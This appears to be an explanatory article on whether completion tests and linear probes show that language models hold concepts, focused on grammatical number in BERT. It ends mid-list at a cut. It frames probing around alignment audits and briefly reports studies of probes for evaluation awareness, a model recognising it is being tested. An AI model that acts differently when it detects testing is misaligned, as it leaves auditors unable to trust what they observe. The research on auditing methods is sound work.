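# Completion Tests and Linear Probes as Evidence That a Model Holds a Concept

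## What would it mean for a model to hold a concept, and what are the two kinds of evidence?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Language models, image generators and video models are neural networks, and researchers often say that one of them "has" a concept, such as plural, cat or gravity. They base such claims on two kinds of evidence. Behavioral evidence comes from completion tests, in which a researcher hides or removes part of an input, has the model predict it, and scores the prediction. Internal evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the concept from the numbers a network computes while producing its answer.

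The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, which matters in an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has goals, knowledge or dispositions that its developers did not intend or cannot see. An auditor who reads only the model's outputs may miss something the network computes that does not appear in them, while relying only on the internal numbers may lead the auditor to report something that has no influence on what the model does.

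Grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural, is a convenient test case because English speakers agree on the right answers. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the standard example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and has the opposite number from the subject, is called an attractor.

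### Layers, activations and prediction

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from other positions. An activation is the vector for one input at one layer and one position. Much of the research on this example uses BERT, a Google model from 2018. Its smaller version has 12 layers, and each activation, such as the one at "keys" in layer 8, is a list of 768 unlabeled numbers.

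After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. BERT learns by masked prediction. The training program replaces some words with a mask marker and adjusts the network to make the hidden words more probable, given the text on both sides. GPT-type models learn by next-token prediction, in which they receive the text only up to some point and predict the token that follows.

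For a GPT-type model, the test sentence stops at "The keys to the cabinet". BERT also gets the words after the gap, as in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". Those words can show whether the verb should be singular or plural, although "on the table" does not. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) adapted the agreement test to BERT and left out naturally occurring sentences with "is" or "are" because a following noun often reveals the verb's number.

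### The completion test

The test uses the logit margin, which is the model's score for "are" at the gap minus its score for "is". The margin equals the logarithm of P(are)/P(is), so it is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to "are", the correct verb here.

One sentence is weak evidence, because a model that always favored "are" would pass. The researcher therefore also tests a counterfactual input, which replaces "keys" with "key", and checks that the margin turns negative. The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature under test. As a further check, the researcher can change "cabinet" to "cabinets", which should not change the margin's sign.

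Goldberg ran the test on sentences from Wikipedia. The smaller BERT chose the right verb in 97% of the 24,031 sentences with one attractor and 97% of the 254 with four. Three years earlier, Linzen and colleagues had found that an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time) with ordinary next-word training did worse than chance on the harder attractor sentences.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. Suppose a model's margins are −0.5 and −1 for two plural sentences, and −2 and −3 for two singular ones. It answers "is" all four times, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though both plural sentences have higher margins than both singular ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this ranking. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a plural sentence, scores higher than a random negative one. In this example the AUC is 1, while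 guessing would give 0.5. A model that chose the wrong verb every time could have an AUC of 0, which is as informative as 1, because reversing its answers would correctly identify every sentence as singular or plural.

### The linear probe

To build a probe for number, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model without changing it, records the activation *h* at a chosen layer and position, and labels each activation singular or plural. Training then looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

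p(plural) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for plurals and near 0 for singulars. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, the probe searches the 768-dimensional space for a flat boundary with the plurals on one side. The researcher then scores it on new sentences. If it predicts number better than suitable baselines do, such as a probe for randomly assigned labels, number is decodable at that layer and position.

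In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict grammatical number from each layer of BERT. At nouns, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. At a masked verb, a probe can learn nothing about the verb from the input, because the mask marker enters the network as the same vector in every sentence. The verb's number became readable over the first seven layers, which means that information from elsewhere in the sentence had reached the masked position.

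### Four claims in one phrase

The claim "BERT has the concept of number" can mean that number can be decoded from BERT's activations, that BERT uses it, that BERT's output expresses it, or that it generalizes to new tasks. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. A model uses information if altering it inside the model changes the output in the way expected from the concept. Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it read number from both almost perfectly. When they erased the directions this probe relied on from the activation at the masked verb, BERT's choice of verb hardly changed, so BERT did not need that information at that position. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports a similar result for Pythia-70M, a small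 next-token model. They split its activations into component features and found that only some of the features marking plural nouns affected the verb. Removing those features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that a model uses a concept it encodes. Hao and Linzen found eight directions in BERT that separate singular from plural subjects, then moved every activation in layer 8 to the opposite side. BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the change and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after it. The change left BERT's predictions for words without number intact, so the effect was not general damage.

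A model can use information without expressing it, that is, without anyone being able to recover it from the output. For example, a model that reads a whole sentence and answers only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" could work by comparing the subject's number with the verb's. (Linzen and colleagues trained one of their networks on this judgment.) If flipping the subject's number inside the model changes its answer for "The keys are on the table" to "unacceptable", the model uses number. But it normally answers "acceptable" to both that sentence and "The key is on the table", so nobody can tell from the answer whether the subject was singular or plural. The model that leans toward "is" is a milder case, because its margins express number even though the word it chooses does not. Whether a model expresses something therefore depends on which output one examines.

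A model can express a concept without having a general version of it. For example, a model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is" expresses number, but it might be following the rule "agree with the first noun". The sentence "In the offices the key to the cabinets ___ on the table" tests for that rule, because the subject requires "is" while the first noun and the most recent noun are both plural. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) uses sentences like this to distinguish subject agreement from agreement with the first or most recent noun. Ordinary text seldom separates these. Linzen and colleagues found that the sequence of nouns before the verb is enough to get about 95% of cases right.

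Testing whether a model generalizes to new tasks requires more than harder sentences of the same kind. Researchers use a transfer test, in which they give a model a few examples of something new and check whether it continues in line with the concept. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two invented nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. One noun went with pictures of a single imaginary creature and the other with pictures of several, under identical captions, so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. Training changed only the vectors for the two new words. On 2,800 pairs of sentences with up to three attractors, the models then matched verbs to the new nouns more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns.

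Language models make verbs agree more accurately with nouns that appeared often in their training data. Some researchers conclude that the models have learned facts about particular words rather than a general rule. Others think a general rule can develop from many particular cases. The invented nouns had never appeared beside "is" or "are", so memorized word combinations cannot explain why the models succeeded with them. But the models did better with real nouns, which suggests that memorization still helps.

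The later of the four claims do not imply the earlier ones either. A model might express number perfectly while a linear probe finds nothing, because the network stores number in a form that no flat boundary separates. Hao and Linzen similarly note that their method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can never rule one out.

### Two views of what a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the answer determines which of the four claims matter. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and treat most other questions about them as contested.

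On the ability view, to have a concept is to be able to do certain things. Someone has the concept CAT if they can tell cats from other things and draw the right inferences about them. The view appeals to people who doubt that inner representations explain much, or that they exist at all. It also fits the way people credit each other with concepts, which they do without examining each other's brains. Its weakness is that a lookup table containing the right answer to every test item would seem to have the ability. Defenders can reply that a real ability extends to cases nobody prepared for, so the ability view needs generalization as well as expression.

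On the representation view, having a concept means having an internal state that stands for something and has effects because it stands for that thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the default position in cognitive science, and its supporters defend it by pointing to what it explains, for example how people can form endlessly many new thoughts from familiar parts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the view into three criteria for neural networks.

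- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe establishes this.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children", removing number should bring the two to about 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not count, because the model would still be marking the singular.
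- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can be wrong about the property. The test is to correct it and see whether the output improves.

The misrepresentation criterion separates two ways of making the same mistake. Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If changing the activation from singular to plural corrects the verb, the model had the subject's number wrong. If the activation already encoded plural, the error came from a later step. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a set of sufficient conditions without it. Yetman's conditions require the information to support behavior that is robust to small changes in circumstances, but the behavior need not be correct. A person who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will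 reliably get lost, but still has a map. By the same reasoning, a model that always picked the wrong verb could still represent number correctly.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combine behavioral and internal requirements. They start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's five conditions for concepts, which include applying to things in the world, combining into larger concepts and acting as mental causes. They drop the condition that many concepts are learned, since nobody doubts that neural networks meet it, and turn the rest into four tests. They use images from 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", where each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They train linear classifiers on the activations of five image networks to name the images.

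The systems named about 98% of the images correctly, even when a minimal pair changed a single attribute. Probes for one attribute, such as a vertical layout, still worked on combinations absent from their training data, with about 75% accuracy after training on very few classes and more after training on many. Erasing one attribute mostly left the others readable. Every system failed the last test, which checked whether naming depended on the attributes the probes had found. With layout erased, the classifiers still told layouts apart far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that naming relied on a different part of the activation from the one the probes read. They add that the erasure method may instead explain the failure, since it removed only the most prominent linear direction, and repeating it damaged everything.

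| Claim | Ability view | Harding | Lovering and Pavlick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | not required | required | required |
| Used | not required | required | required |
| Expressed | required | not required | required |
| Generalizes to new tasks | required | not required | only to new combinations |

Harding's column leaves out expression because the test of use requires only that the output get worse when the information is removed, and the model that answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would pass it. The column leaves out new tasks because Harding defines representation relative to one task that the researcher chooses.

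The same two results can therefore support different conclusions. Suppose a model fails the completion test on prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", but a probe can decode "plural" from its activations. On the ability view, the model lacks the concept regardless of the probe's result. On Harding's criteria, the question stays open until someone alters the activations and checks the effect on the verb.

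## What does a linear probe's score show, and does it predict behavior?

Researchers call a property decodable based on a probe's score on inputs the probe was not trained on. That score depends on the type of probe, the labels, the choice of sentences and the wording of any prompt, as well as the model. A probe can therefore score well on a property the model never needs, or badly on one the model stores in another form.

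### Training and scoring a probe

The probe for number described above, p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is a logistic regression. With y = 1 for plural and y = 0 for singular, training chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

over n labeled activations. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. The last term penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training sentences. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe has a list of weights for each value and computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), a set of probabilities that add up to 1.

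Researchers usually train one probe per layer, choose the layer and the penalty λ on a development set, and report the score on a separate test set. Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the score, because the highest of thirty noisy scores is partly due to chance. A careful split also puts different words in the training and test sets, since a probe trained on "keys" with the label "plural" can classify that word correctly just by having memorized its label.

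Most studies report accuracy or AUC. The AUC depends only on the direction *w*, because adding *b* and applying σ do not change how the inputs rank. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines a probe as a direction and scores it by AUC. Some researchers skip training and set *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions can separate the training examples completely, so even a perfect score does not identify a unique direction. As its penalty shrinks toward zero, a logistic probe approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

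### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

An activation usually preserves which word it came from, so a flexible probe with enough data could learn any labeling of words, including one that has nothing to do with the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by pairing each real task with a meaningless one. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

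They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using linear probes and multilayer perceptrons (small neural networks with one or more hidden layers between input and output).

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
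| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large perceptron learns random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe provides better evidence, although it also memorized 71.2% of the random tags. Shrinking the probes reduced this memorization with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help the perceptrons.

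Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on a network that passed ELMo's word vectors through random, untrained layers. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and the untrained network, and that probes there use it as a shortcut for predicting the tag.

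Selectivity still depends on how the researcher sets up the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In the paper's setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p. A label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, while a label takes about 5.5 bits if the probe gives 45 tags equal probability.

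Bob does not start with a probe, though, so the total has to include the cost of getting one to him. In the online version of the code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

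L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | activations, probe trained so far)

A probe that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code. Another version charges directly for the information in the probe's weights.

With a large perceptron on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was modestly higher for real tags (97.5%) than for random ones (91.9%). The code that includes the probe's weights took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code took 96 and 515. On the word-vector layer below, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still needed a longer code, 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

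### Information that a probe can use

The preference for simple probes has critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if probing asks how much information activations R carry about a property T, the right measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), so every probe underestimates the information the activation carries about the property, and the probe with the lowest loss comes closest. On this view, it is a mistake to count a probe's power as a flaw. It is also a mistake to penalize memorization, as selectivity does, because anyone who learns a language has to memorize facts about words.

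Their argument implies, as they accept, that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S alone, and processing data cannot add information, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce identical activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. The same reasoning covers any network that keeps sentences distinct, even one with random weights. Researchers would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

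Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and they call for a definition of ease. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had posted one two months earlier. They fix a family V of permitted predictors. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

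I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be much smaller otherwise. For example, an encrypted message carries all the information in the original, but a predictor that can't decrypt it gets nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing a message can't increase ordinary mutual information.

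A linear probe estimates usable information when V is the set of linear classifiers. A rise in the probe's score from one layer to the next then means that the network has rearranged the information so that a flat boundary separates the classes better. This answers the objection, but the result now depends on the choice of V. One reason to choose linear classifiers is that a network's later layers begin by applying linear operations to the activation. But those layers also apply nonlinear operations, so the information the network can use may differ from what a linear probe can use.

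### Scores that come from a correlated feature or a prompt

Control tasks with random labels detect memorization, but not a probe that predicts the right labels from the wrong feature. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof that accuracy cannot detect this either. Let T be the target property and N a different, "nuisance" property, each either 0 or 1. Two possible scores are s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. Under s₂, every positive case scores at least 1 and every negative case at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUC of 1, even though s₂ changes when only N changes.

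Klein tested for this in two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, Klein trained probes to predict whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then applied the probes to reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Klein divided the average change in score by the gap between the average scores of the two service classes, so 0 means the food opinion had no effect and 1 means it had as much effect as a real change in service. This ratio ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 among the Qwen probes whose AUC statistically matched the best one (0.966), and from 0.25 to 0.63 for Gemma. A probe with a high AUC for predicting service opinions could therefore be responding largely to opinions of the food.

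The cause was mostly the training data. In another setting, Klein made first-person wording coincide with negative reviews, and the probes came to depend on the wording, although the two are unrelated in natural reviews. When the training data no longer linked the two properties, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Choosing among probes by their accuracy on cases where target and nuisance disagree also helped. In a setting with biographies of surgeons and nurses, that choice reduced the effect of changing the person's gender from 0.22 to 0.13 for Qwen, and adding probes trained after the gender directions were removed reduced it to 0.03. Both changes lowered AUC by less than half a percentage point. These remedies work only for nuisances the researcher has thought of and labeled.

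Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, raise a more direct problem for alignment audits. Researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The probe's score measures how well the resulting direction separates new examples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score was +0.94 with one pair, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third, although all three used the same test announcement. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had published correlations with opposite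 signs, and both fall within the range Noël found.

Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair of prompts was stable. When Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items, the estimated reliability was 0.87. The directions were also stable for a given pair. Two directions computed from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score.

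The test set was also flawed. Its "testing" examples were multiple-choice questions and its "ordinary use" examples were real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from scrambled labels, which contain no information about evaluation, reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. Noël recommends reporting such a baseline and using about nine or ten prompt pairs instead of one. The study does not address whether models recognize tests. It covers directions computed from averages, but a trained probe also learns from prompts that somebody wrote, so an auditor has reason to check the probe the same way.

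### Decodable but unnecessary

A probe may legitimately find the right property in a model that does not need it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, deliberately created this situation. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help a network with the task. They then trained a probe to predict tense from the network's activations on sentences in both tenses.

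In one typical network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses, the probe reached 82.9%. For the number of the subject, the probe reached 78.8% when the network was trained on singular subjects only and 79.5% after ordinary training. The probe was a small perceptron, so it may have learned part of the task itself, but that would not explain why its scores were similar for the two networks. The words that marked tense or number differed between the probe's training and test data, which rules out simple memorization.

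Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above guessing, and they found that networks without the pretrained vectors also encoded properties their task did not require. A language model is trained on an enormous range of text, so almost any property of language is useful to it somewhere. A probe's score cannot show whether the property matters for the particular behavior an auditor is studying.

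*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. In one model the direction scored 0.632, clearly better than with shuffled labels, yet removing it from the activations did not change how often the model switched answers. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model had no effect either. In a third model the direction scored 0.778, and removing it reduced switches by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score, but they show that a direction can have a statistically significant score without affecting behavior. Establishing that a direction affects behavior requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which erases what a probe found.

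### Why a low score does not show absence

Suppose a network stores grammatical number in two entries of an activation. Plural is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), singular is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and all four are equally common. Each class averages (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. Logistic regression reaches its lowest loss with all weights at zero, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 every time. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the activation carries one bit of information about number, but a linear classifier can use none of it. A perceptron with a small hidden layer would classify every case correctly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

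Real networks contain nonlinear encodings too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers. Whether a linear probe succeeds on such encodings depends on what it is trained to predict. If the seven days sat evenly on a circle, a straight line could separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for "Tuesday" would succeed. But a linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 would explain only about two thirds of the variation, because day 7 lies next to day 1. With concentric layers, no flat boundary separates the inner layer from the outer one.

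The labels may also use different categories from the model's. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear encoding makes sense only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the property and the set of inputs. A negative result likewise applies only to the conditions tested.

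A stronger probe is less likely to miss a nonlinear encoding but more likely to learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A perceptron was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, but the perceptron scored slightly higher, 93.0%, on the random control task. They think the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, but the raw scores alone would not establish this.

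### Do probe scores predict grammatical behavior?

If a probe measures how well a model represents grammar, models with higher probe scores should make better grammatical choices. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-type, BERT-type and encoder-decoder models.

For the internal evidence, they used probes that recover a sentence's dependency tree. The tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, a link joins "prints" to "aggravate". The main probe, called a structural probe, learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance

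‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

between the transformed activations of two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from the predicted distances, and the score is the share of correct links. A second version allows only a rotation followed by stretching or shrinking along each dimension. A "head-word" probe predicts the word on which each word depends, and so has to get the direction of the link right. They trained all three on parsed news sentences after subtracting each word's initial vector, to reduce the influence of word meaning.

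The behavioral evidence comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 minimal pairs in 67 sets that cover 13 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as the "aggravate" and "aggravates" versions of the sentence about Nina. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-type models compute this by adding up the log probability of each token given the text before it. For BERT-type models, the program masks one token at a time and adds up the log probabilities of the masked tokens.

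A better model might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to grammar. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that do not change with context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, to keep grammar out of the task. They trained it on the layers where the syntax probes had done best, then fitted the regression

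BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

with each model as one data point. The adjusted R² is the share of the differences between models that the probe score explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation version | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
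| GloVe control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| GloVe control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntax probes was a statistically significant predictor of BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe explained about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models. One version of the control probe, which is unrelated to sentence structure, explained more, though its effect was tiny. Combining the structural and control probes in one regression left the adjusted R² at 0.051.

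The results for single phenomena were similar. The structural probe explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy on subject-verb agreement, although agreement should depend on sentence structure. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant result was for anaphor agreement, the match between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to. The structural probe had an adjusted R² of 0.27 there, and the rotation version had 0.36. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.30, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the anaphor result as a possible coincidence.

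Averaging over whole trees could hide a relation between probe scores and behavior at the one link that matters. The researchers therefore examined four difficult sets of pairs, two about agreement and two about questions and relative clauses, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, such as the one from "prints" to "aggravate". In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time for most models. If each were right 60% of the time independently, they would match in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The researchers also compared each model's probe scores on sentences it got right with those on sentences it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed a significantly higher average for the correct ones in at least five models.

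The study gives strong reason not to use a tree probe's score as a substitute for a grammar test. But 32 data points are too few to support its conclusion that probing does not predict performance at all. A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval for this difference of about −0.4 to 3.0 points, so a modest relation remains possible. The models also tended to do well on BLiMP, which left little variation in scores for any probe to predict.

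The result is compatible with the models using a representation of grammar to choose verbs. The probes looked for complete trees drawn according to one set of conventions, and a model may represent what it needs in another format. Choosing "aggravate" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on the links among the other words. In Hao and Linzen's experiment on BERT, reversing the encoded number of the subject reversed the verb's number, which shows that a linear encoding can control agreement without anyone reconstructing a tree.

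The tree conventions are a poor match for subject-verb agreement. In a sentence whose verb is "have alarmed", the word that agrees with the subject is "have", but the tree links the subject to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues had to discard such sentences when they looked for critical links, which left 236 of 1,000 pairs in one agreement set. For most of that set, even a perfect tree would not contain the link between the subject and the word that agrees with it. A fairer test would probe for the subject's number at the point where the model predicts the verb. The study also did not include an intervention, which, unlike a correlation, could show whether a model uses the tree.

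### Five tests of one grammatical rule

Different tests can lead to different conclusions about whether the same model knows the same rule. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) applied five methods to the larger version of BERT to study its knowledge of "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain environments. For example, "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. A word that permits "any", such as "not", is called a licensor. "Any" must also be within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence it governs, which is why "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable. The study used 136,000 generated sentences covering nine environments, including negation, questions and conditionals.

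| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on BERT judges single sentences | Perfect within one environment; weaker in some environments left out of training |
| The classifier must judge both sentences of a minimal pair correctly | Nearly perfect when the pair differs in "any" or "ever"; worse for licensor and scope |
| The classifier must only score the acceptable sentence higher | Nearly perfect throughout |
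| BERT fills in a masked word, with no further training | 76–93% for "any" and "ever"; from high to low for licensors, depending on the environment |
| A probe predicts whether a licensor is present and whether "any" is in its scope | Nearly perfect for presence; inconsistent for scope |

Someone who ran only the third test would conclude that BERT had mastered the rule, while someone who ran only the probe would conclude that it had a weak grasp of scope. The results disagree partly because of how they are scored. The second and third tests use the same classifier's outputs, but the second requires the scores to fall on the correct sides of a fixed threshold, while the third requires only that they be in the correct order. Accuracy and AUC differ in the same way.

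As a baseline, Warstadt and colleagues ran the probe on word vectors that ignored word order, and it detected licensors almost perfectly. The probe's success at detecting licensors with BERT therefore reveals little about BERT's grammar. The baseline did worse than BERT on scope, which depends on how words are arranged, so the probe's scope result with BERT is more informative, though less impressive.

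The methods also covered different parts of the rule. The masked-word test works only when two sentences differ in a single word, but changing the scope means moving a word, so BERT's completions could not confirm or contradict the probe's result on scope.

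## What does a correct or incorrect completion show?

The result of a completion test can depend on how it is scored. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___", where the expected word is a category like "bird". The larger BERT model ranked the right category first in only 44% of the sentences, but ranked it in the top five in all of them and always gave it a higher probability than a wrong category. Whenever its first choice was wrong, BERT had repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative.

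Scoring the top answer measures what a user would see, but counts sensible alternatives as errors. Scoring the probability of the right answer gives partial credit, but that probability falls when several wordings would be good. Comparing two candidate answers, as the logit margin does, avoids both problems but can hide how small the gap between their probabilities is. Another of Ettinger's tests compared the right word with words of the same kind, such as "lipstick" with "mascara". The larger BERT gave the right word the highest probability in 79% of passages, but the lead was more than one percentage point in only 59%.

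Researchers can also compare margins across a minimal pair. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word like "not". Let *m* be the score of the answer that fits the negated prompt minus the score of the answer that fits the plain one. The two measures are:

- accuracy on negated prompts: how often *m*(negated) > 0
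- sensitivity: how often *m*(negated) > *m*(plain)

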